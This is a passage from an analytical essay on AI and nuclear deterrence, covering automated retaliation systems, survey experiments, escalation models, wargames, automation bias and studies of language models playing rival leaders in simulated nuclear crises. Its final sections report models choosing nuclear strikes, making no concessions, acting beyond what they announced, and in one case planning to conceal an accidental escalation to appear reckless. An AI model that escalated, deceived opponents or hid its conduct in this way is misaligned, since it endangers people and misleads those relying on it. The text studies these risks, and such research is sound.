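The side searching for enemy forces can also misjudge how well its search works. Horowitz argues that people often overestimate how well a new technology works, and a military that overrates its AI surveillance might take more risks in a crisis. A navy that wrongly believed it had found every enemy submarine could start a war it would have avoided if it had known the limits of its sensors. Assured retaliation therefore prevents an attack only if the potential attacker knows that retaliation is assured.

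### Threats that a leader would not want to carry out

States use nuclear threats to deter nuclear attack, but also to protect allies or to keep territory they have seized. Threats of the second kind are harder to believe because carrying one out would probably bring nuclear retaliation. If the target defies the threat, the leader who made it has a strong reason not to act. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

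Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader takes steps that make nuclear war more likely rather than promising to start one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he makes a fall more likely, and the other may give in to stop him.

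A threat can work even if it creates only a small risk of war. Suppose the target values a disputed territory at 5 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should give way once holding on adds more than half a percentage point to the chance of war. The leader making the threat runs the same risk, so the contest favours whichever side will tolerate more of it.

Another way to make a threat believable is to give up the ability to withdraw it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, only the other driver can avoid a crash. An automated commitment applies this idea to weapons. A leader hands the execution of a threat to a machine in advance, so that the leader cannot easily withdraw it.

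The best-known example is the fictional Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will explode the country's nuclear arsenal if anyone attacks and which nobody can switch off. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter on the appeal of such a machine: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Its weight on retaliation is w = 0 by design. The owner's threat is credible because rivals cannot deter the machine once it is running.

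### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly similar system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials first had to activate it. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

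Historians and former officials disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the most common account is that the system checked for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, gave authority to local commanders and fired rockets that transmitted the launch order. This version leaves people less to decide than the one with the official in the bunker. Perimeter may still be active in some form.

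In both versions, people remained between the sensors and the missiles, so Perimeter was closer to automated delegation than to a doomsday machine. It used fixed rules and no machine learning. The American system also had an automatic part, but it came later in the sequence. A human had to activate the emergency message before the system delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

Perimeter could have made the Soviet Union safer in one respect, because leaders who believed that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. That benefit required only that Soviet leaders trusted the system, but Perimeter could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet machine fails to deter an attack because the government has not yet announced it when the bombers take off.

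In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles might leave a US president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Schwartz and Horowitz disagreed, but wanted to know whether such a system would make threats more effective.

### The experiment on the British public and parliament

The survey's scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents to both versions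 learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| **Versions each person saw** | one | one | both, in random order |
| **Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier if NATO crossed the line?** | yes, by 12.3 points | yes | no clear difference |
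| **Did it make people less willing to cross the line?** | yes | no clear difference | yes, by about 9 points |
| **Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier?** | yes, by over 13 points | yes | no clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human one. Overall support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. The second survey dropped the sentences saying that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. Without them, the effect of automation on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

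In an August 2026 magazine article, the researchers wrote that automation made the public "over 13 percentage points" more likely to expect a launch. Their published paper gives 12.3 points for the first survey. The article mentions more than 1,000 citizens, so its figure may come from the second survey.

MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge. The nine-point difference in a sample of 117 is a net shift of ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the machine and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Expected losses alone would not explain this caution, since more uncertainty around the same estimate leaves the expected loss unchanged. They also suggest that MPs might find a retreat easier to defend to voters if they could point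 to an unprecedented machine.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop*, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent when Putin's threat was ambiguous, 38.5 per cent for the explicit human threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Making the threat explicit therefore added much more to its credibility than automating it did.

The experiment measured opinions about a hypothetical war, and few MPs are experts on nuclear strategy. Participants were also told that the machine existed and was on, which a real government would find the hardest thing to determine. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems fair, because most people's answers did not depend on who or what would launch the weapon.

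### What the trigger leaves out

An automated threat works as its owner intends only if its trigger fires in every case the threat covers and in no other. The wording of the experiment shows how easily a trigger can fail to do this. Putin's threat covered missiles and aircraft used against Russian forces in Estonia, but the machine's trigger was a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, with no mention of Estonia.

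The machine would produce a false positive if NATO moved fighters to a base in Poland purely to defend Poland. The move would count as a deployment of strike aircraft, so the machine would launch, although NATO had done nothing Putin had forbidden. It would produce a false negative if NATO destroyed Russian units in Estonia with artillery and ground troops. Putin would surely regard that as the kind of intervention he meant to prevent, but the machine would do nothing.

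Adding a clause such as "in Estonia" would close one gap and open others, as with the air-defence order. Even a rare error becomes more likely with more chances to make it. If the sensors record 1,000 aircraft movements in a crisis and the machine misreads one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 10 per cent.

Human threats can be vague without creating this problem. In the first public survey, explicit threats reduced people's support for any military action in Estonia, including kinds that Putin had not mentioned. People seem to have responded to what he meant as well as what he said. A machine that acts only on its written trigger would give its target an incentive to look for actions just outside that trigger.

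False positives also weaken the threat itself. Let h be the chance of a launch if the target crosses the line, and f the chance if it does not. The threat gives the target a reason to comply worth

(h − f) × C.

A machine that is equally likely to launch whether or not an adversary complies gives that adversary no reason to comply, however frightening it is. In the first public survey, automation raised h by 12.3 points and f by over 13, so the gap between them did not grow. Among MPs, the gap went from about 12 points to about 11, based on the averages in *Out of the Loop*. The comparison is rough because h and f come from two separate questions, but it suggests that a larger penalty for crossing the line does not explain why some respondents became less willing to cross it.

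Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could encourage the target to back down. This makes sense if the owner would then switch the machine off. If the machine will stay on regardless, the target faces much the same risk of an accident even after giving up the territory.

The target also has to know what the trigger is. The owner of a rule-based system could publish the rule, but that would show rivals how to get around it. The owner of a trained model could publish only the specified trigger. The model might have learned a different criterion for what counts as a deployment of strike aircraft, so a rival could comply with the published trigger and still set off the system. Schwartz and Horowitz note that machine-learning systems are more opaque than fixed rules and may make errors that Dead Hand would have been less likely to make.

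Finally, the target has to believe that the machine exists. No state would show its rivals the code, since they might find a weakness in it. A government might instead stage a test, stake its reputation on a public announcement, or tell its rivals privately. A government that is lying could do the same, and the lie is attractive because it offers some of the benefit with none of the accident risk.

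A false claim to have an automated retaliation system can strengthen deterrence even if the target doubts it. Suppose the target thinks a human leader would carry out the threat with a probability of 0.3 and a machine would do so with a probability of 0.9. If the target sees a 10 per cent chance that the machine is real, its overall estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.36, which could be enough to change a close decision. A state that has actually built the machine accepts the whole risk of accidents, but may gain only the same 6 percentage points if the target is equally doubtful.

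### Whether leaders would tie their own hands

The strongest reason to think that states will not automate nuclear retaliation is that leaders dislike giving up control. Horowitz uses this point against the more alarming predictions about nuclear AI, many of which assume that governments will act against their own obvious interests. In 2016 the head of the American bomber force wanted a crew in the new B-21 partly because of its nuclear mission. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China, France and Britain have also made some commitment of this kind, but Russia has not. Even the Soviet Union, which feared a decapitating strike, kept people in its Perimeter retaliation system.

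But leaders have given up some control before, as when American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in some circumstances. A leader losing a war, or one who trusts a machine more than his own generals, may judge the risk differently from a secure leader. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, later named Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. There is some dispute about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

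The reply is probably right that most governments will not hand the launch decision to a machine. It is less reassuring about governments that keep a human in the decision but allow only a few minutes to approve a model's assessment. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles because it showed suspiciously few of them and radar had not detected them, according to War on the Rocks. An officer with less time and more trust in the system might pass such a warning on. A state in that position would take on much of the risk of automation but gain no extra deterrence, because it would not have announced a threat.

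The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* observes that international efforts to restrict autonomous weapons have paid less attention to the nuclear risks posed by those weapons and by networks of AI decision aids.

Secure second-strike forces do not remove every motive for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening these forces as the surest protection against automated threats, but they say this would reduce the incentive to build such systems "at least for defensive purposes". In their scenario, Putin wants to keep what he has taken. A leader with that aim could be entirely confident in his submarines and still want a more believable threat. Britain's own nuclear weapons did not fully protect it against such a threat either, since some of its MPs still became less willing to defend Estonia.

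## How two systems can escalate when each follows its own rules

Two sides' AI-enabled systems can drive each other into a conflict that neither owner wanted, even if both work exactly as specified. Most such systems would act many times in a crisis, and a rival's systems would respond to each act. A doomsday machine, by contrast, would act once and leave its owner little to decide afterwards.

### A model of two reactions

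Suppose state A answers every hostile act with one that is a times as severe, and state B answers with one that is b times as severe. Once each side has replied, the severity has changed by a factor of

a × b.

The exchange dies out if the product of the two multipliers, ab, is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. If the level starts at 10 and each side makes five moves, it ends at about 3.5 when both multipliers are 0.9 and about 26 when both are 1.1. An officer might think the second rule, which is to hit back 10 per cent harder, is a sensible way to deter attacks.

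Neither state can tell from its own rule alone whether the exchange will grow or die out, because that depends on the product of a and b. If A responds with 1.5 times what it receives (a = 1.5) and B with 0.6 times (b = 0.6), the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies out, even though A overreacts every time. The exchange grows if a is 1.3 and b is 0.9, because the product is 1.17, even though B always gives back less than it received.

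Escalation that depends on both systems' multipliers is also hard to find in testing. Suppose A's engineers give their system a multiplier of 1.2 and test it against a simulated enemy with a multiplier of 0.8. The product is 0.96, so the level falls in every test. B's engineers do the same and get the same result. When the two real systems meet, the product is 1.44, and ten moves raise the level from 10 to about 62. Neither system has a bug, and more tests would not help unless the engineers guessed the other side's multiplier.

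Real governments do not respond in fixed multiples or measure severity on a shared scale. The lack of a shared scale can make escalation worse. If both sides use a multiplier of 0.9 but overestimate the severity of what they receive by 25 per cent, their effective multipliers are about 1.13, and the exchange grows even though both sides believe they are calming it down.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

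In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference book. Used copies started at $35.54. According to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and both prices rose again the next day.

Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the prices (quoted in Druett, 2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a price of $2.2 million reaches $23.7 million in ten days, and the price did peak at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

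Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath to cover its costs. But neither rule included a maximum price.

The spiral was slow, with one round a day. Starting at $50, the same rules would take about six weeks to reach $1.7 million, so the sellers had plenty of time to step in. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath eventually noticed and lowered the price. A slow exchange gives people time to correct an omission, but somebody has to be watching, and at OpenAI in June 2026 people let the run continue even though they were watching it.

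### The flash crash and the idea of a flash war

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the regulators' findings. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on an American share index. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

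Trading volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and a poor one when other programs were buying contracts and reselling them seconds later. Suppose those programs trade 100,000 contracts in a minute. The selling program sells 9,000 in the next minute, and if those sales set off more reselling, the program sells more in the minute after. A human broker would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the program's instructions did not include the price.

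The program was only part of the cause. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the agency that regulates American futures, wrote that there was "no one culprit". He noted that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce when the sale began. The sale was worth over $4 billion, and within minutes traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the disruption. The futures exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

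Paul Scharre has popularised the idea of a "flash war", in which military systems escalate at the speed of trading programs. In a 2018 CNAS piece, he points out that regulators can use circuit breakers to halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no equivalent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests building similar mechanisms into military AI.

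A market's circuit breaker works because the exchange can stop all trading, whether or not the traders agree. Regulators can also examine the trades afterwards and change the rules for everyone. No outside authority has such power over two states at war. An army could build a similar cutoff into its own systems, but the enemy's systems would keep running.

More reassuringly, the analogy also fails because a trading program can send thousands of orders in a second, whereas a destroyer has to sail to its target and a missile battery runs out of missiles. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation sorts military systems by how quickly they require decisions. Cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence run at machine speed. Loitering weapons, which circle an area looking for targets, and supply systems are usually slow enough for people to take part in decisions. A literal flash war is therefore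 most plausible in cyberspace. It would probably spread to ships and missiles more slowly, unless a government had authorised its forces in advance to respond to a cyber attack with force.

Nobody has yet observed a flash war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the dangers that many accounts attribute to military AI, and criticizes this literature for paying less attention to how AI might help a state in bargaining.

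### Time to change the rule

Classical deterrence assumes that leaders control their own forces and have time to choose. In the reaction model, whether an exchange grows depends only on ab, not on speed. If ab is below 1, a faster exchange ends sooner. Speed does affect whether anyone can change a or b before the exchange has done serious damage.

Suppose both multipliers are 1.1 and a commander needs ten minutes to notice that an exchange is growing, find what the rule left out and correct it. The same omission and correction then lead to different results depending on how fast the sides move. If they take turns at one move an hour, the commander can correct the rule before the next move. At one move a minute, the level rises from 10 to about 26 by the time the correction takes effect. At one move a second, ten minutes allows 600 moves, and both forces would run out of weapons long before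 the last one.

Leaders also need time to talk to each other. A government whose system has hit the wrong target may want to apologise and offer to stop. The apology is of little use if the other side's systems have already retaliated, because the other government then has its own attack to explain.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States and Japan on the other. All three countries had large numbers of autonomous weapons and AI decision aids.

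In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyber attack meant to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision aid. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The allies then held a naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. They had set their missile defences to full autonomy for the exercise, and China only watched.

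China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets. The fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, though the American side said it would otherwise have considered attacking China's carriers.

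RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the foundation's account, though, none of the escalatory steps clearly depended on speed. The foundation puts more weight on misunderstanding, because the Americans could not work out the purpose of the one-ship blockade and China may have regarded attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk. If China saw them that way, it would have seen the allies kill a crew in response to the loss of some machines. But the allies had lost a cargo ship and faced a submarine campaign against their trade, so they may have seen their response as proportionate.

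The game therefore bears on a dispute about whether unmanned weapons make escalation less likely. Some people consider these weapons safer because they put fewer soldiers at risk, while others think they increase the danger of unintended escalation. The Forge, an Australian defence site, describes both views in *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation* and sides with the second. RAND judges escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as was mostly true of the allies, and much more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as was mostly true of China.

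Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) examines a similar move, in which a state blockades an area with unmanned vessels that attack any foreign craft within a set distance. Sacks considers this most stable if the vessels work predictably and the other side knows it, because an approaching commander then knows exactly how close a craft can get before the vessels attack.

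That is a good argument for simple, public rules, but Sacks's intruder is a crewed force whose commander can turn back. Suppose instead that both states send unmanned vessels into a disputed strait, with orders to hold the middle and fire on armed craft within 20 kilometres. Each government has announced its rule and each vessel follows it, so the shooting starts as soon as the two sides come within that distance of each other. The Belfer Center expects American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons in a blockade of Taiwan because the weapons could cause escalation and advanced models are opaque.

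One game is weak evidence about how often this would happen. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the foundation notes that a wargame's course depends on who takes part. Nobody played the same crisis without autonomous systems, so the escalation might have happened anyway. In 2020 neither country had deployed such systems on a large scale, so the game relied on assumptions about how they would behave.

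A single game can still reveal a path to war that planners had not considered. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads to unexpected insights. Testing a particular hypothesis takes a different kind of game, described in an essay on War on the Rocks, in which researchers control the variables and play many times. CSIS moved toward this approach in 2023 by running its crisis games as a randomised trial.

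### Whether a human check works

Armed forces usually answer these worries by promising human control. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision, while a human "on the loop" can step in while supervising a machine that acts by itself. Neither arrangement will slow an exchange if the human approves whatever the machine proposes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other information and checking it. According to the psychological research reviewed in Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, people are slow to trust an algorithm, but they trust it more as it proves reliable and may keep trusting it despite evidence that it is wrong. Keeping a human in the loop does not appear to prevent this. People can make less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they often do when they share one with colleagues. Johnson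 notes that Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

Some of the research is encouraging. Johnson cites a study in which people taught about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias will become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That may be right if the experience includes seeing the system fail. An officer who has seen it give a thousand correct answers has good reason to trust the next one, and the first mistake the officer encounters may be a serious one.

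The best-known case of a human check that worked is Stanislav Petrov's dismissal of a Soviet missile warning on 26 September 1983. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in a bunker outside Moscow monitoring the computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches when the system reported one missile and then four more. He decided it was a false alarm. Defense One (2015) reports that he did not alert his superiors. It contrasts him with the programs in the flash crash and argues that a human in the loop can act as a "human circuit breaker".

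Petrov was right to be sceptical even of a fairly reliable system. Suppose such a system gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000 and never misses an attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. But if a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, about 91 per cent of alarms are real. An officer who gets a false alarm on such a night would find it much harder to dismiss, and would need evidence from outside the alarm system.

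Petrov had such evidence, because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and could wait for the radar. He was also lucky that the error was implausible. If the satellites had reported several hundred missiles, the same reasoning would have favoured passing the warning on. A modern system that combines satellite and radar data into one assessment might be more accurate, but the officer would have less to check it against. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that people who cannot see the basis for a machine's decision can only follow it, even if they have plenty of time.

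The reported near-seizure of the Chinese ship over a chatbot's error is evidence for both sides. Human checks missed the error while the report looked routine, but caught it once someone had a reason and enough time to question the report. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The overall success rate of human checks is hard to estimate. A failed check can end in a crash and an inquiry, while a successful one usually leaves no trace, so the record probably makes human checks look worse than they are. Still, the Patriot case and the laboratory research both suggest that a person with a few seconds and only the machine's own assessment is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

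### Limits, and why a state might refuse them

Some limits would lower a multiplier. A government could forbid its systems from attacking a crewed vessel in response to the loss of a drone, or require every automatic reply to be milder than the attack. It could also add time by requiring a ten-minute wait before any reply outside the state's own territory, or a human decision before any reply that would exceed the previous level.

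One side can stop an escalating exchange alone, but doing so has a drawback. The table shows what happens if B opens with an attack at level 10 and the exchange runs to its end.

| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Total damage to A | Total damage to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53 | 47 |

If B keeps a multiplier of 1.2, A has to reply at less than 83 per cent of each attack for the exchange to die out. At 80 per cent, it dies out slowly, and A suffers more damage than B. If both sides instead accept a multiplier of 0.9, the damage to each falls by more than three-quarters, and A does not have to be nearly as restrained.

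A might therefore accept a limit only if B does too. A might also worry that B has less reason not to attack if it knows A's replies will always be weaker. Pausing also carries a risk. If A waits ten minutes before each reply and B does not, B has time to strike several more times. In RAND's game, the allies' more careful mix of human decisions and unmanned forces left China to decide when to escalate. Sacks notes that Chinese strategy stresses seizing the initiative, often by escalating before the enemy can respond, so a one-sided pause would look especially dangerous to American commanders.

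Some limits are worth adopting unilaterally. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game about safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, considers the existing rules inadequate for unmanned craft. Some require round-the-clock lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot provide.

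The players were considering rules to prevent accidents, which are probably easier for a navy to accept than holding back under attack. A limit on automatic replies could also be fairly easy to accept. Suppose both multipliers are 1.1, but A's systems need a commander's approval to go above level 20. Starting from 10, A's systems can reply in full for the first several moves, after which A's replies stay at 20 and B's at 22. The exchange stops growing even though B has accepted no limit. B could still open with an attack far above 20, and A would then need a commander who was awake, reachable and able to decide quickly.

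## How language models behave as opposing leaders in simulated crises

The multipliers in the reaction model are invented. Researchers have studied how AI systems respond to one another by having language models play the leaders of rival states and recording what the models chose.

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which one model at a time played all eight countries in a 14-day simulation. Each day, the model chose each country's actions from a fixed list that included peace talks and nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out that it was the only model not trained on people's judgements through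 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with the scenario.

Those models are now several generations old. Later studies have confirmed that a model's answers depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. They have also found large differences between models. In one study, adding a sentence or two of instructions removed much of the escalation.

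### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. One player led State Alpha, which had the larger and more accurate nuclear arsenal, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army.

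On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

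| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical nuclear use (450 or higher)** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Strategic nuclear threat (850 or higher)** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war (1,000)** | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| **Wins without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 games, all except GPT-5.2's game against itself.

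The first row probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. It includes every action from 450 up, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, which a model could make before using any nuclear weapon. According to Payne, strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times. The game also had an accident rule that sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a higher one, and the table counts the higher one.

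The models made no concessions in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, including a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating action they chose was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only one of its six appearances in games without one. If its nine crossings had been spread at random among the 14 appearances, the probability of a crossing in all eight deadline appearances would have been about 3 in 1,000. The true probability is higher because two of the appearances without a deadline came from the same game, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

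On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, and whichever side held more at the end of the turn would win everything. It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The deadline may not have been the only cause, because Payne used different scenarios for games with and without one. The games without a deadline concerned a wavering alliance or a shift in power between the two states. Those with a deadline included a threat to overthrow the government and a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 may therefore have responded to the higher stakes as much as to the shortage of time. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the two, though he thinks timing mattered more. In earlier rounds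 of the nuclear-attack scenario, the game did not enforce the deadline, and GPT-5.2 held back even though Payne's prompt included the claim that survival depended on striking first. This supports his view, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

### One chosen nuclear war and two accidents

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. It did so on the fourth turn of a game in which its prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack. It reasoned that it would soon lose the chance to strike first.

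The other two cases resulted from the accident rule. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the higher action. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in another, and the rule raised both to 1,000.

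The paper contradicts itself on this point. Four of its footnotes state that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out nuclear war, while the main text and four other footnotes attribute both cases to the accident rule. The accident rule is the more convincing explanation. 1,000 is one rung above 950 and three above 725, so both cases fit the rule. GPT-5.2 also described its 725 move as "multiple tactical strikes" on military targets, which closely matches the wording of that option and not the wording of the option for attacking cities.

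Accidents affected 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. Although prompted to consider it, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Models had little reason to do so, since the opponent could not have checked the claim. Gemini planned to stay silent and take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human bias of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

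### Errors in predicting opponents

Payne compared each prediction with what the opponent did. On average, Claude was wrong by 85 points, GPT-5.2 by 97 and Gemini by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underpredict aggression and Gemini to overpredict it. These averages are hard to interpret because the steps on the ladder are unevenly spaced. All the conventional actions fall between 3 and 100, while the nuclear ones run from 125 to 1,000, so a few nuclear turns can dominate the averages.

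Between half and two-thirds of the predictions were within 50 points. The most damaging errors came when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points of territory and needed 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and went on to win.

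Gemini made a similar mistake. It wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike" but then predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. An engineer who estimated GPT-5.2's multiplier from its early turns would have been just as wrong about its last turns.

The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions either. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but between 200 and 500 on the escalation scale, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see how its announcements compared with its actions in recent turns but did not adjust.

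Opponents rarely backed down after nuclear threats. After any nuclear-level action, the other side lowered its own escalation level 25 per cent of the time. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents backed down without being threatened.

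### What the rules rewarded

Some of this escalation follows from the objective that Payne's game set. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A territorial lead of 5 won the game. A side that made a tactical nuclear strike (450) therefore gained territory from one that launched an all-out conventional war (100).

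Another rule rewarded using a nuclear weapon before threatening the enemy's cities. Until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, the game scored such a threat at 350 instead of 850. Against an opponent at 100, the first tactical strike therefore tripled the gap a later threat would create, from 250 points to 750. Payne wanted threats to carry full weight only after a state had shown it was willing to act, in keeping with Schelling's ideas about credibility.

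Concessions had almost no value under these rules. A side that made one fell further below its opponent and lost more territory than if it had returned to its starting positions. It could not bargain for anything in exchange, because no settlement could end the game. A game ended when one side gained a decisive lead or surrendered, when both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, or when time ran out. A player that understood the scoring would therefore have had little reason to concede, although Payne found the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

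The scoring rules Payne lists also subtract nothing for dead civilians or ruined cities, which are most of the harm in a nuclear war. Nuclear strikes did destroy part of both sides' armed forces, which made later fighting harder. The models did not see the formula, but they saw the balance of territory every turn and could work out what changed it.

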